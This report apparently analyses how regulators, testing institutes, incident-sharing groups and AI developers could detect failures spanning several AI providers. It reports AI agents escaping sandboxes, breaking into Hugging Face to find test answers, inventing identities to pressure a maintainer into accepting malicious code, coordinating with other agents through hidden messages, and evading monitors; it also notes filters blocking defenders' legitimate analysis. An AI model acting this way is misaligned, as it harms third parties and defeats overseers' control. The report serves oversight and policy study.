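| Bank | Plans and tests for keeping important services running | Yes, if the Treasury has designated the supplier and the service is systemic |
| Electricity company | Protection of the computer systems behind essential services | Not in general |
| Telecoms company | Protection of its network, and removal of equipment from a vendor the government considers a security risk | Not in general |
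| Hospital | Safe care for patients | Not for a general-purpose model, although makers of medical devices must show that their products are safe |

Strong authority over customers can partly make up for weak authority over suppliers. In 2022, for example, the UK government ordered telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, which it could do without controlling Huawei. But regulators can't learn from an order to stop using a supplier whether that supplier and its replacement would fail together.

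The law may move closer to the model used in financial regulation. The July *Financial Stability Report* expects the UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help make sectors on which finance depends, such as energy and telecoms, more resilient. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would bring large data centres under regulation and let regulators designate suppliers that are critical to essential services. An AI supplier could be designated if an electricity company or hospital depended on it heavily enough.

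Even then, each regulator would see only part of the demand on a shared supplier. In the earlier example, 20 banks would together send provider B an extra 10,000 requests a minute if provider A failed. If the Treasury designated B, the regulators could compare that total with B's spare capacity and tell the banks to find other backups or plan to send B less work.

But if the banks accounted for only a tenth of the demand that switched to B, B would face 100,000 extra requests a minute. The regulators might persuade B to keep room for the banks' 10,000 and believe they had solved the problem, but retailers, hospitals and companies in other countries could fill that space before the banks used it. To prevent this, B would have to reserve capacity for the banks, or somebody would have to collect switching plans across sectors and borders. In November, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, made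 a similar point about tests of new models, calling for more international cooperation because AI "does not stop at the borders", according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

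## What can AI regulators and state testing institutes add?

An AI regulator can examine a model regardless of who uses it, whereas sector regulators see an AI provider mainly through their own sector's customers. The European Commission has the strongest powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of *general-purpose models*, such as GPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks.

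State testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have no comparable powers, but several leading developers voluntarily let them test models. In July 2026 AISI gave seven models the same kind of task and found that two companies' models had acted against real people and organisations. Neither the Commission nor the institutes seem to have published a planned test in which different companies' agents interacted.

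### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, prefers to start with technical talks with the provider. It can use formal powers if talks are not enough, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the provider to reduce the risk. It also allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

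Under Article 101, a provider that denies access to a model can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, that access can extend to source code, model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), hosting infrastructure and any access the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing.

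The Commission has so far used its powers lightly. It first sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, MLex (2026) reported in September. In early November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because the incident reports it had did not give it an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 4 December a spokesperson said it had still sent the two companies only information requests. It may open formal proceedings against both as early as this month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

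### Can the Commission test several models together?

The wording of the evaluation power suggests that it covers one model at a time. The Commission requests access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" from that model's provider, and the July rules use the same phrase. But one of the two grounds for an evaluation refers to the systemic risks of "models", in the plural, which would fit a risk that several models create together. Neither text mentions or forbids a joint test.

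The Commission could probably get the same result with two decisions. It could require access to provider A's and provider B's models during the same two weeks, appoint the same outside experts for both, and connect the models in a closed environment. The experts would only need to ask both models the same questions to look for correlated errors.

The Commission could also help explain such errors, because it can request documentation on how a provider trained its model and on what data. Outside researchers usually can't see this information.

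B might object to a joint test. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and B could argue that a failure that appears only when its model interacts with A's is not a risk of B's model. B also has reason to worry about its secrets. Before fining A, the Commission has to show A its preliminary findings. A's outside lawyers and technical experts can then see the documents on the Commission's file, which might include B's. They have to keep the documents confidential, and the Commission can withhold some in exceptional cases.

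If a joint test found a problem, the Commission could settle who should fix it. Providers can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. For example, if two companies' agents use different definitions of "deadline", both companies could commit to one definition. The risk would have to be systemic, so a mismatch that caused only a few late deliveries wouldn't qualify.

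A recall would be a much blunter remedy, because withdrawing a popular model from the EU market could itself cause displaced load.

### Two agents, several authorities

The AI Office's jurisdiction also depends on who built the product around the model. Under Article 75, as amended in 2026, the Office alone supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems.

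If OpenAI's own shopping agent dealt with Anthropic's own sales agent, the AI Office could therefore examine both. But if a French company built a buyer's agent on Claude and a German company built a supplier's agent on GPT, national authorities would supervise the agents and the AI Office would supervise the models. No single authority would then be responsible for the whole transaction.

A national authority that can't get information about a model can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. But this procedure is for investigations of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some used in education or the courts, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that orders office chairs.

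*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that rules built around individual models or systems will probably fail to address risks that arise when agents operate in the real world. Most of the EU AI Act's substantive duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, and the EU has delayed these until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Until then, national authorities will have few rules to enforce against agents that fail together.

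### Do the rules apply before release?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their *sandbox*, a sealed test environment, and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Days later, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, as Fortune (2026) reported. Lawyers and politicians have since disagreed about whether the exemption covers such cases.

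A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a middle position, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty.

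According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), testing a model before anyone uses it is arguably exempt from the Act. But if a company gives the model to its own staff for everyday work, the Act arguably applies unless the company developed and uses the model solely for scientific research. Pistillo still calls the question open. He also notes that providers of models covered by the Act must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar approach, in which the Commission would treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment.

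The dispute matters little for outages or displaced load, which affect services already on sale. It matters more for agents, because interaction failures are best found before customers connect the agents. On the official's reading, the Commission could not compel a test of an unreleased model. But most of the competitors' agents that a new model will interact with are already on the market, so the Commission could demand access to those and would need voluntary cooperation only from the new model's developer.

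### Access by agreement

AISI gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with major developers, according to Euronext. The UK government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI. AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. It can test models before release, and developers sometimes let it switch off safety filters that ordinary customers can't.

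Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and also relies on agreements. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Testers need no agreement to test *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. In 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

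Until August 2026, the EU depended on developers' goodwill too. In the spring, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model (The Decoder, *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*), while the AI Office struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. In June, Anthropic agreed to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join its access programme (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

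Voluntary access is a particular problem for joint tests because every developer has to agree. If each developer has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, a test of two companies' models has a 64% chance of going ahead, and a test of five companies' models has about a 33% chance. An institute that already has access to several companies' models needs less from developers, but it may still need permission to connect one company's model to another's.

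### One test, two companies' models

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which agents practise attacks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' cyber filters off and with open internet access. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs:

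| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents had caused real-world harm.

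Mythos misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, so the two companies' models shared a pattern only loosely. If the models were equally prone to such behaviour and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing website, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Several of the ten runs may therefore reflect one agent's idea.

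The test was partly at fault, because in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. A company that tested only its own model might struggle to tell whether the model or the test had caused the problem. AISI had also tested five other models, which behaved properly, and this suggests that the set-up alone was not the cause. That evidence is limited, though, because those models had only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in one run in five would complete nine runs without misbehaving 13% of the time.

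Anthropic could have discovered Mythos's behaviour by testing it alone, so most of this was not a cross-provider failure. The messages between agents are closer to one, but AISI's public summary does not identify which models left them and which used them. If a GPT agent had used accounts that a Mythos agent created, neither company could have reconstructed the sequence from its own logs, but AISI could have because it ran both agents.

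AISI has since studied similar behaviour more safely, using simulations. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Similar simulations would be a good starting point for testing several companies' agents together. The July incident also shows why such tests need strong isolation, since a state institute can itself put the public at risk by running powerful agents with their filters off.

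### What the institutes have tested together

National institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2025 the network held a joint exercise on testing agents. Singapore led one part, on data leaks and fraud, and the UK led another, on cybersecurity. The institutes gave open-weight and proprietary models tasks from public benchmarks. Their main aim was to learn how to test agents well, so the exercise is better evidence about test methods than about which agents are safe.

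Singapore and Korea also ran an exercise of their own on how to build a realistic test environment, according to Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). The tester should reach the agent as a user would, reproduce its memory and tools faithfully, and keep the test away from live systems. The article does not name the agents tested or give any results.

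These exercises were joint in that several institutes took part, but neither appears to have made agents from different providers interact. Adding that interaction could be a fairly small step for an institute that already simulates an agent's tools, since it could replace one of them with another company's agent.

The main difficulty would be the number of runs needed. Seven models form 21 pairs, so AISI's 122 runs would give each pair fewer than six. Running each pair 43 times, as often as AISI ran Mythos, would take 903 runs. If seven institutes shared the work, each could take three pairs and do 129 runs, about as many as AISI did in July. Singapore AISI warns that results are hard to compare across different settings, so the institutes would all need to use the same environment.

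### Data centres, open models and foreign companies

AI regulators and institutes can contribute much less on shared infrastructure. The institutes' agreements focus on models and research, so the institutes would not normally learn through them that two providers depend on the same cooling system. The Commission can request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but only to evaluate that model. The Act also defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models, so an ordinary cooling fault is hard to include. An attack on a shared data centre would be easier to cover, because providers of these models must protect their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

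Open-weight models are easy to test but difficult to repair, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that restricting a model might not matter if it remained available on the internet. He also said that the AI Office could not restrict models at all, but that seems to conflict with Article 93. The companies that host an open-weight model may also add different safety filters, so a test of one company's version might not apply to another's.

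The Act covers any provider that offers models in the EU, wherever it is based. According to Fortune, the AI Office's new staff will monitor Chinese companies such as DeepSeek as well as American ones. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe would still be difficult. AISI names no Chinese developers as partners, but it could download Chinese open-weight models without an agreement.

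The AI Office is adding 38 people, only about one for each company that received its first information requests, so it can't test every combination of providers' services. It could sensibly start with the agents that the largest providers build on their own models, because it supervises most of these directly and many customers are likely to use them.

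## What can incident reporting and sharing groups find?

The AI Office and the state testing institutes can't test every combination of services, so they have to guess which ones are likely to fail. Incident reports can show them which combinations have already failed. An incident-sharing group collects reports from many organisations and looks for connections that none of them could see alone. In principle, it could cover more providers, suppliers and deployers than any other kind of tester. The groups operating in December 2026 cover much less than they could, and deal mainly with security.

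### How three reports can explain what one can't

Suppose an insurer, a retailer and a hospital use AI assistants from three different providers. One afternoon, all three give incomplete answers for about 40 minutes. Each organisation investigates, can't explain the fault, records its best guess and closes the case.

| Field | Insurer | Retailer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end (UTC) | 14:02–14:41 | 14:03–14:40 | 14:02–14:43 |
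| What users saw | Answers cut off halfway | Answers cut off halfway | Some blank answers |
| Provider | A | B | C |
| Model version | New last week | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cloud region | Ireland | Ireland | Frankfurt |
| Gateway software | Version 4.2 | Version 4.2 | Version 4.2 |
| Best guess | The new model | A busy afternoon | The hospital's network |

The combined reports make all three guesses unlikely, though each is reasonable on its own. The faults began within about a minute of one another, at three providers and in two cloud regions. The only supplier all three organisations share is the maker of the gateway that passes their requests to the models. The group can now ask that company what happened to version 4.2 at 14:02.

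The match could be a coincidence. If 90% of the group's members use version 4.2, three members picked at random would all have it 73% of the time, compared with 2.7% if only 30% use it. The group therefore also needs to know which members had no fault that afternoon and which version they were running.

Matching faults by time alone works less well as a group grows. Suppose 1,000 members each have one unexplained fault a week, at random times. About 80 ten-minute periods each week would contain three or more faults by chance. Reports that gave only a time and a description would be of little use to a large group, because it also needs the suppliers and versions to tell a real cluster from a coincidence.

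A few more fields would help with other kinds of failure. For failures involving agents, investigators need an identifier for each agent and message to match one company's log with another's. For an attack, they need the accounts, passwords and internet addresses the attacker used. It would also help to record whether the backup worked, what the organisation had recently changed, and whether the fault caused harm or only could have.

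### How two companies found they had the same incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of this kind of matching. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July to look for the answers. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

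Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind them. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had found the same storage account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. OpenAI describes these matches in its technical report on the incident.

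The two companies had been in touch for three days before they compared the relevant details. If Hugging Face had found the server name by 16 July and posted it to a group that OpenAI was watching, OpenAI could have recognised its own server. It might then have stopped the tests before 19 July, when the agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI could have found the problem alone, so this was not strictly a cross-provider failure. In late May, its staff had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, after another alert, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The breach is still a good test of incident reporting, because two companies held the evidence and the victim could not tell where the attack had come from.

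Hugging Face's disclosure also revealed a problem that did span providers. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. A company that kept a second commercial provider for such an emergency might have had its requests blocked by both. Each provider would probably have concluded from its own records that its filter was working correctly.

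### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

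Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for OpenAI to have to report it, Mission Local reported.

Most of the incidents on the law's list involve actual death, injury or a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack by a model that causes over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. This counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

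Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these conditions to the breach soon after it became public. They thought two were arguably met: the agents had deceived OpenAI, and a test of hacking skill was not designed to provoke deception. The hardest to meet was the increased risk of catastrophe, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws probably would not have covered the breach either.

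Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company often can't know whether a model was being deceptive until somebody investigates, which is what a report is supposed to prompt. The Office of Emergency Services replied to critics that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That reply is weak when a developer's own unreleased model has attacked another company, though it would be a good one if a criminal had stolen OpenAI's payroll records.

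Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, and none of them triggered California's AI law. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A lower threshold would still miss most cross-provider failures, because SB 53's list of reportable incidents doesn't include outages or ordinary mistakes. If ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down for a week and cost their customers billions of dollars, SB 53 would not require the companies to report it.

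The reports would also be hard to match. The law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Suppliers, versions and the time of day are optional. Deployers don't have to report incidents. Members of the public can send reports, but the office only has to review those from developers.

From January 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries that combine the incidents and remove the names. Nobody could identify a common supplier from them. The office could look for one itself if it asked for more detail in the reports. How it will sort and prioritise reports is still undecided, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*.

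### What the EU requires

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. But GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an outside investigation, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The Commission can ask follow-up questions, as it did in November, and can evaluate a model itself.

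Another EU rule, Article 73 of the AI Act, will require providers of AI systems in high-risk uses to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025), which accompanied draft guidance. The Commission expected this duty to begin in August 2026, but that was before the EU delayed most of its other rules for high-risk systems.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance for treating each incident as the fault of one system on one occasion. Their example is German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms reacted to one another until prices rose, with no explicit agreement and no broken algorithm for any station to report. They want the guidance to recognise harm that arises from interactions or builds up over several events, and to give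 users, researchers and whistleblowers a confidential way to report incidents.

Reports from outsiders are probably the more important of these changes. In the earlier example of the misread "deadline", neither company would have thought it had anything to report, but the customer whose goods arrived late would have known something went wrong. The petrol example is a weaker case for incident reports, because a single driver would not notice the pattern. Someone would have to compare prices at many stations over a long period.

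### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief recommends that governments:

1. require companies to report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not;
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
5. specify which data developers must keep;
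6. try out *safe harbours*, which limit a company's legal risk if it reports early and candidly;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

Hugging Face knew within days that agents had attacked it but not whose they were, so better identification of agents would have helped it most. A duty to report near misses during testing could have covered what OpenAI discovered in May and June, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

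The recommendations focus on developers, but in the example of the three assistants, all three models worked properly and the fault was in the gateway. A reporting system would miss that fault unless deployers and gateway companies could report too.

### Which voluntary groups exist?

Companies can also share reports without a law that makes them do so. Some of the best-known efforts have not started yet.

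| Effort | Who takes part | What they share | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's exchange | Large AI developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Agreement reached, but its use was unclear in November 2025 |
| Gold Eagle, the White House's coordination group | AI developers, infrastructure companies and US agencies | Software flaws found with AI | Launched in July 2026 and still expanding in September |
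| US AI information-sharing centre | AI companies, infrastructure companies and US agencies | Threats to AI and from AI | Planned since 2025, with no public sign of a launch |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Backed by more than 120 technology organisations | AI security incidents and near misses | Draft proposal in August 2026 |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Under an agreement, members tell one another about exploitable flaws, attempts to break into or manipulate their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the details of how members use the agreement were unclear. Members could use it to warn one another about agents that escape from tests. The agreement covers only national security and public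 safety, so it would not cover an ordinary outage.

Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI can now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several companies may waste time on the same flaw. Government and industry engineers check the reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and work on repairs, according to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). The White House would not say which companies take part. Participation is voluntary, and the US Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run the group, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

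Gold Eagle could catch flaws in software that many providers use, which are an important kind of shared dependency. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in Artifactory, a program that other companies also use to store software packages. OpenAI reported the flaws directly to its maker, JFrog. A clearinghouse could have helped warn the other users, but it would not help anyone discover that two providers share a cooling system.

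The planned US centre could connect reports from different industries. Banks, hospitals and water companies already have their own information-sharing centres, so an insurer and a hospital with the same AI fault would normally report to different ones. The AI centre would be the first devoted to a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

President Trump's AI Action Plan ordered the creation of the AI information-sharing centre in 2025. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was still going through government and that he knew of no launch date. He also wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already do, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*.

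In the meantime, companies can follow CISA's playbook for sharing AI security incidents with the agency. About 150 specialists helped write it, partly through two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. CISA's future role is uncertain, though. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House left CISA out of the new task force, and that experts warned the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure companies as a result.

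SAFE would come closest to what the three organisations in the example needed. An alliance led by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed it on 4 August. Members would report security incidents and near misses in confidence and analyse them together. Their reviews would examine models, tools, monitoring, human decisions and suppliers, and no single company could control the findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The alliance has invited others to help write the rules. But SAFE is mainly about security, and the incomplete answers were not an attack. None of the four efforts is clearly meant to receive reports of incomplete answers.

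### Why companies hold back

Companies worry that whatever they share could be used in a lawsuit. A US framework called CIPAC used to protect executives who discussed security incidents with competitors and officials, but the Department of Homeland Security ended it in 2025. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began in mid-2026 and will run for an initial two years, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026).

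ANCHOR-CI lacks the old liability protection. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health industry's sharing centre, said the government must deal with the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Competition law is a particular problem for displaced load, because competitors would have to reveal their spare capacity to find out whether one provider could absorb another's customers, and that could look like collusion.

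A safe harbour is the usual way to protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS, proposed one. But a careless company could then report a failure mainly to escape responsibility for it. A narrower safe harbour would avoid this by stopping courts from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving victims free to sue. Hugging Face, for example, could still have relied on its own logs as evidence.

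Companies also want to protect trade secrets and their reputations. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that governments let companies anonymise and combine their reports. Such reports work well for counting incidents but badly for explaining them. In the example of the three assistants, the group could remove the names of the insurer, the retailer and the hospital without losing anything, but the reports would be useless without the name of the gateway.

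A group could handle this by giving the full reports to a small neutral staff. The staff would look for matches, contact the gateway's maker privately, and name it to members only if they confirmed the fault. Large AI providers would still be hard to disguise because there are few of them.

Reports of near misses are the hardest to get. Nobody outside the company knows about a near miss, so reporting it may bring the company only embarrassment and extra work. Yet these reports can be the most useful, because they arrive before the harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore counts near misses as incidents. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, expects them to be the most valuable part of SAFE, because the news rarely covers an agent that tests a boundary and fails.

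For example, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in May. If OpenAI had shared that discovery in June, AISI could have watched for the similar messages that an agent left on GitHub during AISI's July tests.

Reluctance to report is especially damaging because a group needs several reports to see a pattern. Suppose a fault affects 20 organisations and the group needs three reports to notice it. If each organisation has a 5% chance of reporting, the group will notice the fault only 8% of the time. If the chance rises to 20%, the group will notice it 79% of the time. Making reports easier to file could therefore matter more than making them longer. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a brief notice first and the details later when an urgent report would get in the way of repairs.

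### Turning reports into tests

A sharing group can tell the gateway's maker that version 4.2 seems to be at fault, but it can't demand the company's logs or order a repair. A regulator that ran the group could do both, but companies might then tell it less. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other government agencies. One solution would be for a neutral body to collect the reports and pass only the serious, unrepaired faults to a regulator.

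Reports also come too late to prevent the first failure. Customers who used Claude and kept Grok as a backup could have learned of a shared weakness in Memphis from incident reports only if a smaller fault there had already affected both. Past reports would not show how much demand would move to ChatGPT in an outage larger than any before.

A group can get more use from each failure by turning it into a test. After the fault in version 4.2, for example, the group could write a short program that sends long answers through the gateway and counts how many arrive complete. Every member, including those that never had the fault, could run the program before installing version 4.3.

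After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model attacks the systems around it during a cybersecurity exercise. Models attacked those systems less often, in some cases at least 100 times less often, with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. If OpenAI shared the test, Anthropic and Google could run it on their own models, and a state institute could compare all three companies' models.

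Someone would have to choose which reports deserve this effort. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes sorting incidents partly by checking whether each one belongs to a wider pattern and by picking out near misses that matter to other developers. SAFE's draft includes a shared catalogue of reusable tests, and a standards body that the three largest developers have proposed could also maintain one.

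The tests would need protection because future models could find published ones online or learn them in training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. A group could publish a few examples for everyone to practise on and share the rest only with testers it trusts.

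## Can AI developers test one another?

AI developers already have many of the tests that a sharing group would want, along with the computers and specialists to run them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's models. They tested one model at a time, so they learned little about failures that involve both companies' services. They later discussed a binding agreement to do more tests, but neither appears to have announced a signed deal. Both are also planning a standards body with Google, but that body might not run any tests itself.

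### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) in June and early July. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and described its tests in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025). All six models were already on sale. Both companies used the ordinary APIs, but each relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the other could complete its tests.

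Anthropic mainly looked for harmful tendencies. An agent built on Claude invented a situation and played the user in a long conversation with the model under test. Another Claude model then scored the conversation. In one case, the agent posed as a partner in a wealth-management firm that wanted to earn higher fees. GPT-4.1 recommended putting 55% of a cautious 68-year-old widow's money into shares and other risky assets, including cryptocurrency.

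OpenAI tested how Claude handled conflicting instructions, attempts to get around its safety training, difficult factual questions, and opportunities to scheme. The main results were:

| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Anthropic | Excessive agreement with users | A problem to some degree in every model except o3 |
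| Anthropic | Sabotage hidden from a monitor | Claude succeeded more often, largely because the test software suited it better |
| OpenAI | Obeying the right instruction when two conflict | Claude generally did well |
| OpenAI | Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Not making up facts | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made up more |
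| OpenAI | Not scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

The exercise seems to have confirmed known weaknesses more than it revealed new ones. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI also found some of the less conventional tests useful, such as those for whistleblowing, where a model reports wrongdoing without being asked.

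### A rival's model is harder to test

Developers have deep technical knowledge mostly of their own models. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it gave them tools in a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all conversations. Often a model wrote that it was using a tool and then stopped before using it. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, which did not work with its test software, and any test that required reading a model's private reasoning.

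To test how Claude handled conflicting instructions, OpenAI used prompts that people had found while trying to fool OpenAI's own models. Claude may have done well partly because nobody had searched for its particular weaknesses. Both companies warned against exact comparisons between their models.

Using Claude to grade responses could also have distorted Anthropic's results. Kim and colleagues found that models overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own company. Bowman and colleagues hid the models' names from the grader, but that would not help if the grader shared a blind spot with the model it was grading. Still, o3 did at least as well as Claude on most of Anthropic's tests, so any favouritism was too weak to put Claude ahead on those tests.

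### Testing two models is different from testing them together

Anthropic's tests included thousands of conversations between Claude and OpenAI's models, but Claude was acting as the tester. To look for interaction failures, the companies would have to give both models ordinary jobs. For example, Claude could sell office chairs and GPT could buy them, while a separate tester checked whether the right number of chairs arrived on the right day. Anthropic could probably have adapted much of its software for such tests.

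The exercise came closer to finding correlated errors. Five of the six models were too ready to agree with users, which suggests that the two companies' models share a weakness. But the published scores are mostly averages for each model, which don't show how often two models fail on the same prompt.

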